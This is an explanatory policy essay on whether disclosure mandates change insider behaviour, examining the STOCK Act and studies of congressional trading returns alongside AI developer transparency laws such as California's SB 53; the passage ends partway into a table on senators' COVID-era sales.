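# Do disclosure mandates change insider behavior? Congressional stock trading and the rules on AI transparency

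## Disclosure mandates and the congressional trading rules

A disclosure mandate legally requires people to report facts about their own conduct but does not ban that conduct. For example, a member of the US Congress may buy shares in a company that her committee oversees, but she must report the purchase within weeks. She is an insider, meaning someone whose position gives them information or influence that outsiders lack. Company officers and AI developers are insiders too.

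A ban would stop the purchase, and one law can combine a ban with a disclosure mandate. In the Congress of 2025–2026, H.R. 7008 would prohibit buying but let a member sell after publishing a notice 7 to 14 days in advance. S. 1498 would prohibit members, their spouses and their dependent children from buying, selling or owning most individual investments. Committees had sent both bills to their chambers by February 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Proposals to Limit Member of Congress Financial Activities* (2026). As of April 2026, no law or chamber rule stopped members from owning particular stocks.

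*Taking Stock of the STOCK Act* (Straus, 2025), presented to a House committee, quotes the House and Senate ethics manuals on why Congress requires its members to disclose their stocks rather than sell them. Unlike officials who regulate one industry, legislators vote on the whole economy, so there is no short list of stocks they could sell to avoid conflicts. Requiring them to sell might also cut them off from economic interests that their constituents hold. The Senate manual therefore treats public disclosure as the mechanism for "monitoring and deterring conflicts".

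The most obvious way a report might deter a member is through fear of detection. If a member buys shares after a confidential briefing, an investigator can compare the reported date of the trade with the date of the briefing. Concern for reputation can deter legal trades too, since they can embarrass a member if a journalist or an election opponent finds them. The market may also discourage trading. If investors believe that legislators know something, they will copy the reported trades and push up the price, so a member who meant to go on buying will have to pay more. This works only if the report comes out while the information is still valuable. Disclosure can also lead to stricter law, because reports give campaigners facts they can use to argue for a ban. Straus counted at least 25 measures to limit or prohibit members' trading in the 2025–2026 Congress by mid-November 2025.

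Disclosure depends on somebody reading the reports and acting on them. Payne (2025), a lawyer at the Campaign Legal Center, argues in *A Legislative Shift in Ethics Reform* that the action is now missing. He points to conflicts of interest that the public can see but that have had no consequences, such as former lobbyists who now lead the agencies they used to lobby. His examples are evidence against relying on disclosure alone, but they don't show how much disclosure deters, because they can't include the conflicts that officials avoided because they would have had to report them.

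California, New York, Illinois and the European Union now require the largest AI developers to publish or report how they manage severe risks, partly in the hope that disclosure will make them more careful. These laws are too new to show whether it does, but Congress has been subject to its trading rules since 2012.

### Annual reports under the 1978 Act

Members of Congress have been required by law to disclose their finances since the Ethics in Government Act of 1978. Each member files a report by 15 May covering the previous calendar year. Under the current U.S. Code, the report must include income, gifts, assets worth more than $1,000, debts above $10,000, positions in outside organisations, and every purchase or sale of securities above $1,000, with its date.

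Members were already reporting their trades decades before 2012, as the Congressional Research Service's *The STOCK Act, Insider Trading, and Public Financial Reporting by Federal Officials* confirms, but the reports could come long after the trades. A member who bought shares on 3 January 2011 had more than sixteen months, until 15 May 2012, to report them, and could ask for an extension of up to 90 days. By then the bill or contract that made the shares attractive would usually have been public for a long time, leaving the market little to react to.

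### What the STOCK Act added in 2012

Congress shortened the disclosure delay with the *Stop Trading on Congressional Knowledge Act of 2012*, or STOCK Act. The Senate passed its version 96 to 3, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 112th Congress > Senate > Vote 249*. The House followed a week later by 417 to 2, and President Obama signed the final text on 4 April 2012.

US insider-trading law generally punishes people who trade on important nonpublic information in breach of a duty they owe to someone, and it was debatable whether legislators owed such a duty. The Act settled this by confirming that members and staff "are not exempt from the insider trading prohibitions" and that each of them owes a duty of trust and confidence to Congress, the government and the citizens of the United States. The same statute introduced prompt reporting, so a change in members' trading after 2012 could come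 from either provision, which complicates any study of the effect of disclosure.

The reporting rule applies to trades since early July 2012. Members must file a periodic transaction report for any trade in stocks, bonds or other securities above $1,000 within 30 days of learning of it, and no later than 45 days after the trade. The rule also covers the president, the vice president, senior executive officials and senior congressional staff.

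The House Ethics Committee's filing guide (2026) explains that a member must report a trade within 30 days of learning about it or 45 days of the trade itself, whichever comes first. If a broker buys stock for a member on 9 July and tells her on 15 July, her report is due on 14 August. If she instead first learns of the purchase from a statement on 30 July, the 30-day limit would fall on 29 August, but the 45-day limit makes the report due on 23 August. A member who places the trade herself knows of it at once, so she has 30 days. A spouse's purchase on 9 July must be reported by 23 August even if the member first hears about it in September. The Clerk of the House then has up to 30 days to post the report, so the public may wait 75 days after a trade even when every deadline is met.

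The rules on families had a gap at first. The older provision on spouses and dependent children applied to reports under one section of the 1978 Act, but Congress had put the new trade reports in another. *The Amendment of the Stock Act and the Prices of Stocks* (Blau, Whitby and Wilson, 2018) mentions the resulting confusion over whether families were covered. In August 2012 Congress passed a law that closed the gap for House filers from 30 September (U.S. Congress, 2012). Executive officials had to report for their families from 1 January 2013, according to the Office of Government Ethics list *Ethics Legislation*. A child counts as dependent if they are unmarried, under 21 and living at home, or if the member can claim them as a dependant for tax. Members do not report the trades of parents, siblings or financially independent children.

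Filers report the value of a trade by ticking a range and don't have to give the exact amount. Because only trades over $1,000 must be reported, the lowest range covers $1,001 to $15,000. The next ends at $50,000, and the highest covers anything over $50 million. For assets that belong only to a spouse or child, the top range is "over $1,000,000", so a $1.1 million trade is reported the same way as a $40 million one.

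Most funds are exempt from prompt reporting. A fund qualifies if it is widely held, outside the filer's control, and either publicly traded or widely diversified. A publicly traded fund that holds only chipmakers can therefore qualify, although the exemption is often described as limited to diversified funds. A member who learns something about a whole industry can trade such a fund and disclose the trade only in the next annual report. Blind trusts, in which a trustee manages the assets without the owner's knowledge, are also exempt.

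### Who supervises the filing

Representatives file with the Clerk of the House and senators with the Secretary of the Senate. Each chamber's ethics committee, made up of the filers' colleagues, oversees the system. In the House, committee staff compare a member's annual report with the one before. When a stock appears for the first time or drops off the list, they look for the trade that explains it. An unreported trade would be hard to spot if the member bought and sold the stock between two year-ends, because the stock would never appear among the year-end holdings.

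The House Ethics Committee treats unintentional errors as ordinary and usually asks for an amended report. It keeps its correspondence with filers confidential. Late filers owe a fee that starts at $200. The House also has an independent investigative body, the Office of Congressional Conduct. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, points out that the Senate has no equivalent.

### What Congress removed in April 2013

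The 2012 Act also required both chambers to introduce, within 18 months, mandatory electronic filing and databases that would let the public "search, sort, and download" the contents of the reports. Reports by members, senior staff and executive officials were all to go online.

Federal employees objected on safety and privacy grounds to having their finances posted online and went to court, and Congress delayed the posting until a study could examine the risks (Congressional Research Service, 2013). In April 2013, Congress passed S. 716, which changed the rules for the legislative branch.

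| | April 2012 | After April 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for trade reports | 30 days from notice, 45 from the trade | Same |
| Members' and candidates' reports | Online | Online |
| Senior staff's reports | Online | On paper request only |
| Electronic filing | Compulsory | Optional |
| Public database | Must allow searching, sorting and downloading | No such requirement |

Staff still had to file, but their reports became harder to obtain, since anyone who wants a House employee's report must now apply in writing with a name, occupation and address. The privacy complaints explain that change reasonably well. They don't explain the last two rows of the table, which also affect members, whose reports stayed online anyway. A scanned handwritten page shows the same holdings as a typed one, but reading several thousand of them takes much more work. As of 2026, members may still file on paper.

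The 2013 amendment to the STOCK Act passed without a roll call in either chamber. Harry Reid introduced it on 11 April 2013, and the Senate passed it that day by unanimous consent, a procedure in which a bill passes if nobody present objects (Congressional Record, *Modifying the Requirements Under the STOCK Act*, 2013). Eric Cantor asked for unanimous consent in the House the next day, and the Congressional Record (2013) notes only that "There was no objection." The bill history in ProPublica's *S.716* and a news report from the time, NPR's *Congress Repeals Financial Disclosure Requirements For Senior U.S. Officials* (2013), agree. Obama signed the bill on 15 April. *Unreadable Political Trades* (Dong, Xu and Yu, 2026) instead gives the House vote on the amendment as 417 to 2, with John Campbell and Rob Woodall dissenting, but those are the totals and dissenters in the roll call on the STOCK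 Act itself on 9 February 2012 (Congressional Record, 2012).

The mistake affects a comparison in the paper but not its data on trades. Dong and colleagues describe the two men as opponents of the amendment and contrast the single trade report they filed between them with an average of 18.6 reports per legislator in the sample. The two had in fact voted against the law that created the reports. Because there was no recorded vote on the amendment, nobody can tell which members wanted the change.

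### Abnormal returns and benchmarks

Researchers use the reports mainly to test whether members beat the market, usually by measuring abnormal returns. A stock's abnormal return is its return minus the return a benchmark predicts for it over the same days. Researchers choose the benchmark, and the simplest is an index of the whole stock market.

If a member buys a share at $100 and it trades at $106 thirty trading days later, the return is 6%. If the index rose 4% over those days, the abnormal return is 2%, or 200 basis points (a basis point is one hundredth of a percentage point). For a sale, researchers flip the sign, because a good sale comes before a fall in price. If a member sells at $50 and the price drops to $47 while the index falls 1%, the stock's return is −6% and its abnormal return is −5%, so researchers credit the seller with +5%. Dong and colleagues call this adjustment for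 direction.

Calculating percentages like these requires only the stock, the date and whether the member bought or sold, all of which the reports contain. Dollar profits are less precise because the reports give amounts only in bands. An abnormal return of 2% on a purchase in the $15,001 to $50,000 band is worth between $300 and $1,000.

The choice of benchmark can determine the result. Suppose the stock in the first example usually moves one and a half times as far as the market. A model that accounts for this predicts a return of 6%, so the abnormal return is zero.

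Blau and colleagues ran into this problem when they studied the 2013 amendment. They took the 50 stocks that members of Congress most commonly held and measured abnormal returns over the three days around 15 April 2013, reasoning that prices would rise if investors thought looser rules would let insiders profit. Measured against an index that weights all companies equally, the stocks gained 0.81% or 0.92%, depending on whether the list dated from the end of 2012 or of 2013. Against an index that weights companies by size, the gain was not reliably different from zero. The second index is probably the fairer comparison, since the most widely held stocks tend to be those of very large companies. Blau and colleagues also found gains of about 2% and 0.9%, respectively, on the two indexes over the ten days before the amendment passed. But Reid introduced the bill only on 11 April, so for most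 of those ten days investors had no bill to react to.

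## Three views of what disclosure does to insiders

Blau and colleagues reasoned that share prices would rise in April 2013 if investors thought looser disclosure would let insiders profit. That assumes the stricter rules had restrained members of Congress, and researchers disagree about whether disclosure has that effect. Some think insiders behave better when they know others will see what they do. Others think insiders learn to file the report and carry on as before, while legislators treat the report as a substitute for a real rule. Still others think the effect depends on who reads the reports and what they can do about them, or that disclosure is mainly useful for producing the evidence that later rules need.

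### The case that disclosure constrains

In 1913 the lawyer Louis Brandeis, later a Supreme Court justice, wrote that sunlight is "the best of disinfectants". According to the Massachusetts news outlet CommonWealth Beacon, the idea has been a powerful force in American policy ever since. Brandeis wanted bankers to tell investors what commissions they earned on the securities they sold. He also compared electric light to a policeman. A street lamp discourages thieves even when nobody is watching the street, and a public report can discourage a bad trade even if nobody reads it, as long as the insider can't be sure it will go unread.

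The STOCK Act is based on the same reasoning, because its sponsors let members keep trading but required them to report their trades within weeks instead of in the next annual report.

A disclosure mandate is also easier to write than a ban or a safety standard, because legislators only have to decide which facts matter, not what conduct is acceptable. This is a large advantage for AI, where researchers have not agreed on how to measure whether a model is safe enough to release.

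*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest argument for applying the idea to AI. Governor Gavin Newsom requested the report in September 2024, after he vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. The report draws on the history of other industries. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, but in public they stressed doubt. Lawsuits eventually exposed what they had known, and a 1998 settlement cost them an estimated $200–240 billion over its first 25 years. ExxonMobil's researchers forecast global warming with 63–83% accuracy while the company publicly called such forecasts uncertain. In both industries, the people who knew most about the danger were selling the product, and AI developers are in the same position. The report also cites a 2024 index that scored 14 major developers on how much they told the public.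 The average was 31% for how they reduce risks and 15% for the effects of their models once in use.

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, drew on the report when he expanded his bill in July 2025. In the press release *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, he noted that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already promised to test their models and adopt safety protocols. SB 53 would turn those promises into law and create a "level playing field", so that companies that kept their promises would not lose ground to rivals that broke them. He also stressed that the burden would be limited, since the bill applied only to a few well-resourced companies and let them redact their intellectual property.

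Insiders may also learn something by preparing a report. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007), a comparison of eighteen disclosure policies, notes that some chief executives said they first had to think about their companies' total toxic pollution when a US law made them sign reports on it. An AI developer that has to write down how it would respond to a dangerous capability may likewise discover that it has no plan.

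Some supporters of AI disclosure, however, think it is not enough. Bommasani and colleagues write that "transparency alone is insufficient", because tobacco companies misled the public even after independent scientists had published the evidence. They call their approach "trust but verify" and want outside evaluators, whistleblower protection and incident reporting as well as disclosure.

### The case that disclosure becomes a formality

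The best-known critics of disclosure are the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider. Their 2014 book opens by suggesting that American lawmakers may use no method of regulation more often, or with less success, than disclosure mandates (Ben-Shahar, 2014, *More Than You Wanted to Know*). For an earlier paper, *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2010), they searched the statutes of California, Michigan and Illinois, found several hundred mandates, and reviewed studies of whether such mandates work.

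Critics of disclosure mandates argue that a mandate works only if legislators choose the right facts, the people who hold those facts report them faithfully, and readers find the report, understand it and use it. Simplifying a form doesn't solve the problem, because each form competes with all the others for readers' attention. A US regulator tested and greatly improved its mortgage disclosure, but a borrower signing for a loan still receives at least 50 forms.

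Most of this evidence concerns consumers who face an unfamiliar choice, such as a mortgage or an operation, and it doesn't transfer well to insiders. Journalists and researchers study stock trades, and ordinary voters aren't expected to. Ben-Shahar and Schneider accept that people who regularly make the same kind of decision become expert at it. Ben-Shahar replies that such intermediaries don't need mandated disclosure. That may be true of a restaurant critic, who can eat the food, but a journalist can't see a senator's brokerage account.

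Their political argument applies better here. Ben-Shahar says companies would "rather disclose than be regulated", so disclosure mandates pass almost without opposition. Ben-Shahar and Schneider add that legislators who have passed one may consider the problem solved and avoid the harder work of writing an effective rule. Disclosure can also weaken existing protections. US courts sometimes refuse to enforce an oppressive contract term because the seller hid it, but a seller who handed over the required form can say that nothing was hidden. Similarly, a member of Congress criticised for a trade can answer that she reported it on time.

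Some history fits this argument. Only five legislators across both chambers voted against the STOCK Act, but no ban on owning individual stocks had become law by April 2026. The tobacco case that Bommasani and colleagues cite in favour of transparency also includes an example of displacement. The first federal regulation of cigarettes, in 1966, required a single line on the packet warning that smoking may be hazardous. Tobacco companies had lobbied for that line in place of a stronger warning, and the weak federal rules then blocked tougher action by the states.

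Advocates of a congressional trading ban argue that the problem is owning the shares, which disclosure doesn't prevent. A leader can disclose a holding and still help decide whether a bill that affects it passes. The economists Wei and Zhou, in *Political Power, Personal Portfolios, and Risks for Corporate Governance*, conclude that the STOCK Act has not eliminated the trading advantage of congressional leaders. They ask policymakers to consider a ban on owning individual stocks, or much tighter limits on leaders' trading with independent monitoring.

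Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (January 2026) makes the equivalent criticism of SB 53. On a four-level scale, it rates the law "partial" on three of ten principles, including transparency, "vague" on five, including safety and accountability, and "absent" on two. It concludes that SB 53 provides "disclosure of intentions", but that managing catastrophic risk requires demonstrated capabilities and verified compliance. A developer could publish an excellent plan and fail to follow it without the public finding out.

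These ratings are weaker evidence than they seem, because they compare the text of a law with a list of principles and can't show how developers behave. Some of the principles, such as data ownership, have little to do with catastrophic risk. The vetoed SB 1047 would have scored higher on several of them, according to the same analysis, since it included mandatory audits, a dedicated regulator and power to prohibit a model's deployment. That stricter bill had already failed when California's legislators turned to disclosure, so SB 53 can't have displaced it. It's still unclear whether SB 53 will make a later attempt harder.

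### Can disclosure make insiders behave worse?

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) argues, more troublingly, that people who have disclosed a conflict of interest may feel free to act on it. The experiment involved 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University. Some estimated the value of the coins in a jar, which they saw for about ten seconds from three feet away, and earned more for accurate estimates. Others examined the jar closely and advised them. In one group, the advisers also earned more when the estimates were accurate. In two other groups, the advisers earned more when the estimates were too high, and the estimators in only one of these groups were told so. All advisers also wrote down private estimates, for which they were paid according to accuracy, so the researchers could see how much each adviser exaggerated.

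| Average per jar | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high estimates, hidden | Adviser paid for high estimates, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure more than doubled the exaggeration in the advice. The estimators discounted the advice a little more when they knew about the conflict, but not enough to offset the added exaggeration, so their errors grew. The drop in their earnings was borderline statistically significant.

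The students tended to underestimate the jars, so an estimator who sensibly distrusted inflated advice could end up further from the truth. A second experiment, in Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, reduced this problem by asking 261 people about the sale prices of real houses in Pittsburgh. The advisers knew more about the houses, and their private estimates were fairly accurate. On average, advisers with no conflict suggested about $204,500, those with a hidden conflict suggested $236,137, and those who had to write out their conflict by hand suggested $255,394.

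Cain and his co-authors offer two explanations. An adviser who expects the listener to discount the advice may exaggerate to compensate. An adviser may also feel less guilty because the listener has been warned, which they call moral licensing. Only moral licensing applies easily to a member's stock trades, since she isn't trying to persuade anyone who reads her report. Both could apply to an AI developer that reports on the safety of its own model, because it has a commercial interest in what readers conclude.

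The best reply comes from one of the same researchers. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) noted that advisers in nearly all of the earlier experiments could not avoid the conflict. They first repeated that setup, with advisers estimating the number of filled dots in a grid instead of the value of coins, and disclosure again made the advice worse. Then they let advisers choose between a payment scheme with a conflict and one without. The share who accepted the conflict was 63% when their choice would stay hidden and 33% when they had to disclose it. In a third experiment, with 248 university alumni as advisers, the share fell from 39% to 16%. Most of those who turned the conflict down gave ethical reasons. In the second experiment, advisers who accepted the conflict and disclosed it were no more biased than those who accepted it and did not have to disclose it, so there was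 no sign of licensing.

On this evidence, disclosure should work better on members of Congress than on AI developers, because a member can avoid most conflicts by moving her money into broad funds, while a developer can't give up its interest in selling its model. A developer can still avoid practices it would be embarrassed to report, such as releasing a model without testing it.

Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, remain doubtful, arguing that disclosure does best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the person disclosing is lying. This criticism applies less to Sah and Loewenstein's work, where the benefit came mainly from advisers who declined the conflict of interest rather than from listeners who spotted a lie. But those advisers gave up only a few dollars, while a well-informed legislator or a company with a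 valuable model would give up far more.

### The case that it depends

Fung and colleagues began their research as sceptics and ended it, in their words, as pragmatists, because some of the eighteen policies were costly failures and others clearly worked. They explain the difference with an "action cycle", in which an organisation publishes information, readers take it in and change their choices, and the organisation notices the change and improves its conduct. If any step fails, the policy may have no effect, even if the reports are accurate.

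Readers use information when it matters to their goals, reaches them when and where they decide, and is easy to understand. The hygiene grades of A, B or C that Los Angeles restaurants have to display in their windows meet all three conditions. Even Ben-Shahar and Schneider accept that these grades seem to have influenced diners and led restaurants to improve. The safety sheets that US employers post about hazardous chemicals do much worse. One study found that workers understood only about 60% of the contents, and many could not easily change jobs anyway.

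The same three conditions apply to the people who disclose. They have to care about the readers' reaction, be able to act on it, and understand what caused it. Restaurant owners notice empty tables and can respond, but a company that gives 60 days' notice of a factory closure has already made its decision, so even a furious response comes too late. Fung and colleagues examined eight policies closely and found that only two, company financial reports and restaurant grades, strongly influenced the disclosers' decisions. They also point out that political candidates may be unable to tell that voters dislike their disclosed sources of funding. A member of Congress whose trades annoy voters is probably in a similar position, since an election result doesn't show which votes she lost because of them.

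Organisations may also respond by changing the numbers they report. Some companies appear to have cut their reported pollution by changing how they estimated it. Fung and colleagues therefore expect disclosure to weaken over time unless organised groups of readers defend it.

In the book's final chapter, *Targeted Transparency in the Information Age*, they list six features of problems that suit disclosure:

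- A lack of information contributes substantially to the problem, and a law can supply it.
- People agree on how to measure improvement.
- It is practical to explain the information to the public.
- Readers are willing and able to act on it.
- The people disclosing are able to improve.
- It is acceptable for some people to end up better protected than others.

Congressional trading has most of these features. The date and direction of a trade are simple facts, and any member can stop trading, but voters may not be willing or able to act on what they learn. Frontier AI fits the list less well, because there is no agreed measure of catastrophic risk and the final condition may fail. *Full Disclosure* illustrates that condition with leaded petrol. Congress could have required a label and let drivers choose, but it banned leaded petrol because lead damages children's brains and some communities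 would have stayed more exposed than others. People can't opt out of a catastrophe caused by one careless AI developer, however careful the others are. If that is the risk, the reasoning in *Full Disclosure* favours a binding standard.

The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, answers that difficulty differently. In *Trust but Verify* (November 2026), Singer, Ziosi and colleagues described an "evidence dilemma". AI changes so fast that an early rule may lock in an ineffective policy, but waiting could leave society exposed to serious harm. They see SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for better rules and write that it should not be the final chapter. On this view, SB 53 could succeed before any developer became more careful, if officials learned enough to regulate well. The report builds on the California report of 2025, and the two share a lead writer. According to its notes, one author has since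 joined Anthropic and one adviser has joined OpenAI.

Congress is a good test of this argument, and both sides can use it. Wei and Zhou could make their case for a ban only because members have to report their trades. Sceptics can answer that fourteen years of prompt reporting have produced many proposals and no ban, so a lack of evidence may not have been the obstacle. They also distrust the claim that disclosure works under the right conditions, because its defenders can then blame every failure on poor design. "If disclosure could work, it would be working now," as Ben-Shahar puts it. Fung and colleagues can fairly reply that their conditions predict in advance which policies will fail. Supporters of Brandeis's view can add that the action cycle leaves out part of the effect, since an insider who fears exposure may change course before any reader reacts. Fung and colleagues accept that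 insiders do this.

### What would settle the disagreement

If members' trading or profits fell after 2012 and those of similar investors did not, that would be evidence against the sceptics' view. If nothing changed, disclosure would have failed its best test as a constraint. A published safety framework is weak evidence that the law changed an AI developer's conduct, because several companies had promised one before the law required it. Better evidence would be a developer that delayed a release or added a safeguard because it would otherwise have had to report something embarrassing.

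A mandate could make hundreds of ordinary members of Congress more careful while leaving a few leaders' behavior unchanged, and the average would still improve. Leaders have the most information and the most influence over what comes to a vote. Advocates of a trading ban would lose much of their argument if leaders had lost their trading advantage once they had to report promptly. If the advantage survived, supporters of disclosure would have to accept that the rules work mainly on people with less to gain.

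**Is evasion easy?** Cain suggests that people required to disclose will try to avoid the circumstances that trigger the duty, even when that is a burden. Evasion can be easy in Congress, where late fees start at $200 and members may still file on paper. If the late and unreadable reports covered trades no different from the rest, carelessness would explain them and the mandate could still be working. If they covered the most profitable trades, the insiders with the most to hide would be escaping it. AI developers could also evade the rules, for example by redacting too much or interpreting "incident" narrowly.

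The three views differ on who, if anyone, must act on the reports. Fung and colleagues would expect little from reports that interest only investors looking for stock tips, because those readers have no wish to punish the member. They would expect more if ethics committees, prosecutors or voters responded and members noticed. Evidence that members respond to publicity alone, without any penalty, would favour Brandeis. The Carnegie argument depends on legislators using the reports to write a better law.

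An investigator can check a member of Congress's trading report against brokerage records, but an AI developer's safety claims may depend on tests of a model that nobody outside the company can use. Ziosi and colleagues accept that California still has to strengthen its capacity for independent evaluation. If independent evaluators found that developers' internal practice closely matched their published frameworks, it would be much harder to argue that SB 53 yields only statements of intention. If they found large gaps, the next question would be whether the state acted on them. If no outsider could make the comparison, the public would be trusting AI developers much as it once trusted tobacco companies.

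## Whether members of Congress traded less or earned less after 2012

Researchers disagree about whether members of Congress made unusual profits on their trades before 2012, and a later drop in profits would be evidence that disclosure works only if they had. Researchers agree more about the years since. Most studies find that the average stock a member bought did no better than the market, and senators reported far fewer trades in 2015 than in 2010. It is much harder to establish whether the requirement to report trades within weeks caused either result.

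### Was there an advantage to lose?

The idea that members of Congress beat the market comes mainly from two studies by Alan Ziobrowski and three co-authors. The first, from 2004, covers senators' trades from 1993 to 1998. It compares two hypothetical portfolios, one that bought each stock on the day a senator bought it and held it for twelve months, and one that did the same with each stock a senator sold. Well-informed traders buy stocks that go on to do well and sell stocks that go on to do badly, so the gap between the portfolios measures the senators' timing. The gap was about 12% a year. The second study, from 2011, covers House members in the odd-numbered years from 1985 to 2001 and found that the stocks they bought beat the market by about 6% a year. Ziobrowski told a House committee in 2009 that the results were "conclusive", and journalists repeated both figures for years.

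In *Capitol Losses*, Eggers and Hainmueller (2013) accepted the Senate study's numbers but not its conclusion. The 12% figure is the largest of the study's eight estimates, at most three of which are statistically significant. To get it, Ziobrowski's team weighted senators by portfolio size and trades by dollar value, which lets a few big traders decide the result. Suppose one senator buys $1 million of stock that beats the market by 20%, and nine others each buy $20,000 of stock that matches it. The group beats the market by about 17% when weighted by dollars, but by 2% when each senator counts equally. In the real data, four senators made nearly half the trades. Under the other weightings, the senators' advantage over the market was about half as large and could have been due to chance.

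The House figure is hard to attribute to inside information because the stocks that members sold went on to do just as well as the ones they bought. Ziobrowski's team refused to share its data, so Eggers and Hainmueller worked from the published estimates and had to infer the margins of error.

They then collected 48,309 trades that members reported for 2004 to 2008. Using the same method as the Senate study, they found a gap between the returns on purchases and sales of 0.3% to 1.9% a year for Congress as a whole, depending on the weighting and benchmark. None of these estimates differed reliably from zero.

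Eggers and Hainmueller also worked out what members earned, which nobody had done before. They used each member's year-end holdings and reported trades to reconstruct the portfolio day by day. The average portfolio trailed the market by about 2.8% a year, with a confidence interval of 0.5% to 4.9%. An investment of $100 in the average congressional portfolio in January 2004 would have been worth $69 at the end of 2008, compared with $80 in an index fund. No group reliably beat the market when they split members by party, seniority, wealth, committee and leadership position.

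They offer two explanations for why members had no trading advantage. Members may be ordinary investors, most of whom trail the market. Or members may have had valuable information and declined to use it because a scandal could end a career. Members' annual reports would deserve some credit under the second explanation, but returns alone can't distinguish the two. And if members had no advantage in 2008, finding none in 2015 is not evidence about the STOCK Act's effect.

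Karadas (2019), in *Trading on Private Information*, found an advantage in nearly the same years, but almost entirely among members with powerful committee seats. He sorted 61,998 trades from 2004 to 2010 by the member's party and committee, and measured returns over periods from one week to one year. Over one week, members with powerful seats beat the market at a rate of more than 20% a year, and the Republicans among them at more than 35%. Among these Republicans, those with less trading experience kept their advantage longer, which suggests that they had information rather than skill.

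Annual rates make these gains look bigger than they were, since 35% a year is about 0.6% a week, or roughly $90 on a $15,000 trade. Karadas also divided the data by party, power, experience and holding period, and with so many combinations, a few will show high returns by chance. Eggers and Hainmueller had tested short holding periods too, down to a single day, and found good timing in some combinations and bad timing in others. Still, both studies can be right if a small group had good information for short periods, but its gains didn't show up in the average across all members' trades.

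### Returns under the new rules

Karadas reports that the abnormal returns disappeared after the STOCK Act passed. Krishna writes in *Senators' Abnormal Gains Vanish After STOCK Act* that Ian Cherry, Amanda Heitz and Candace Jens reached a similar result for senators, whose trades had once beaten the market by as much as 8.8% a year. They date the change to a November 2011 broadcast in which the CBS programme *60 Minutes* accused several members of Congress of profiting from inside information. After it, the stocks senators sold no longer underperformed the market.

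*Relief Rally* (Belmont, Sacerdote and colleagues, 2020) is the most detailed study of the years after the Act. It covers 4,378 purchases and 3,881 sales of listed stocks, collected by hand from senators' trade reports, including the paper ones. The stocks that senators bought trailed the main benchmark, a group of companies of similar size in the same industry, by 11 basis points after one month, 28 after three and 17 after six. On a $15,000 purchase, 28 basis points is $42. Only the three-month shortfall is statistically significant in the paper's table, although the introduction has the six-month one instead. After a year the purchases were 34 basis points ahead, which could easily be chance.

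Senators' larger purchases did worse than their smaller ones. Purchases of $250,000 or more trailed the benchmark by 3.9% after six months, although there were only 74 of them. If senators had been acting on good information, they should have put more money into their best ideas, and the larger purchases should have done better.

Belmont and colleagues matched senators' committees to the industries they oversee and found no reliable advantage in most of their tests. But when they weighted trades by dollar value, the stocks that senators sold in industries under their own committees underperformed by 5.7% over the next year. They give this result little weight because it rests on 240 sales and is one of 24 tests. That may be too dismissive, since the estimated effect of the committee match is nearly four times its standard error, which would rarely happen by chance even in 24 tests. But weighting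 by dollars lets a few large sales determine the result.

The result here also depended on the benchmark. Under a common three-factor model, which adjusts for the market, company size and how cheap a stock is, senators' purchases appeared to beat expected returns by 6.5% over a year. Adding a fourth factor, for the tendency of stocks that have recently done well to keep doing well, reduced the gain to less than 1%, which was not statistically significant.

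Bruce Sacerdote and his co-authors later extended the work to the House, using all congressional trades from 2012 to late 2020. "On average, they do average," he told Woods and Wong (2024) of NPR. *Capital in the Capitol* (Chen and Sacerdote, 2026) covers all members and their immediate families from 2012 to 2023, and finds that members' portfolios matched the market at best. Chen and Sacerdote explain this result by showing that members' holdings followed the recommendations of financial professionals, while the timing of their trades followed the mood of small investors on social media.

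These three studies are fairly consistent, although Sacerdote is an author of all of them. *A Dilemma of Self-interest vs. Ethical Responsibilities in Political Insider Trading* (Hanousek, Jo and colleagues, 2023) found instead that senators beat the market by 4.9% over three months, based on trades filed electronically from 2012 to 2019, according to Institutional Investor. Belmont and colleagues report separate results for electronic filings over almost the same years. The stocks senators bought trailed the market by 0.27% after three months and the stocks they sold trailed it by 1.33%, so even the gap between purchases and sales was only about 1 percentage point. Nobody has shown which choices in the data or the weighting explain the rest of the difference between the two papers. Belmont and colleagues' estimate is probably the better guide to the average trade, because purchases did poorly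 under most of their benchmarks.

Members may also gain from owning a stock, whatever the timing of their trades. Belmont and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Ruidi Huang and Yuhai Xuan, who found that companies with members of Congress among their shareholders beat a four-factor benchmark by 9.5% a year. Those companies were also more likely to be takeover targets or to announce surprising results. A member who keeps such a stock files no trade report, so prompt reporting would do little to reduce this advantage. The finding is hard to reconcile with the weak portfolios that Eggers and Hainmueller reconstructed, unless members held only small amounts of stock in the successful companies.

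Some trades can also do well even when the average trade does not. In *Negative Trading in Congress*, Molk and Partnoy (2024) examined about 150,000 transactions from July 2012 to May 2023 and found 587 that would pay off if prices fell, such as short sales and certain options. These gained 1% to 2% within ten to fifteen trading days, while members' ordinary purchases lost a little. Together, the 587 trades were worth about $15.5 million. Party leaders may be another exception, since *"Captain Gains" on Capitol Hill*, by Wei and Zhou, estimates a very large advantage for them.

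### The sales after the COVID briefing

On 24 January 2020, the Senate's health committee received a briefing on the new coronavirus. In the following weeks, before the stock market crashed, Senator Kelly Loeffler and her husband sold up to $3.1 million of stock, and Senators Richard Burr, James Inhofe and Dianne Feinstein also reported sales.

Belmont and colleagues looked at every listed stock that any senator traded between 1 December 2019 and 27 March 2020, and measured how it did from the day of the trade until 27 March. Senators made 56 sales and 55 purchases before the briefing, and 121 sales and 61 purchases after it. The stocks they sold after the briefing fell 9.2 percentage points more than the market, and the stocks they bought fell about 3 points more than the market.

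| Smallest possible value of the sale | Sales after the briefing | Return by 27 March | Return relative to the market |
|---|---|---|---|
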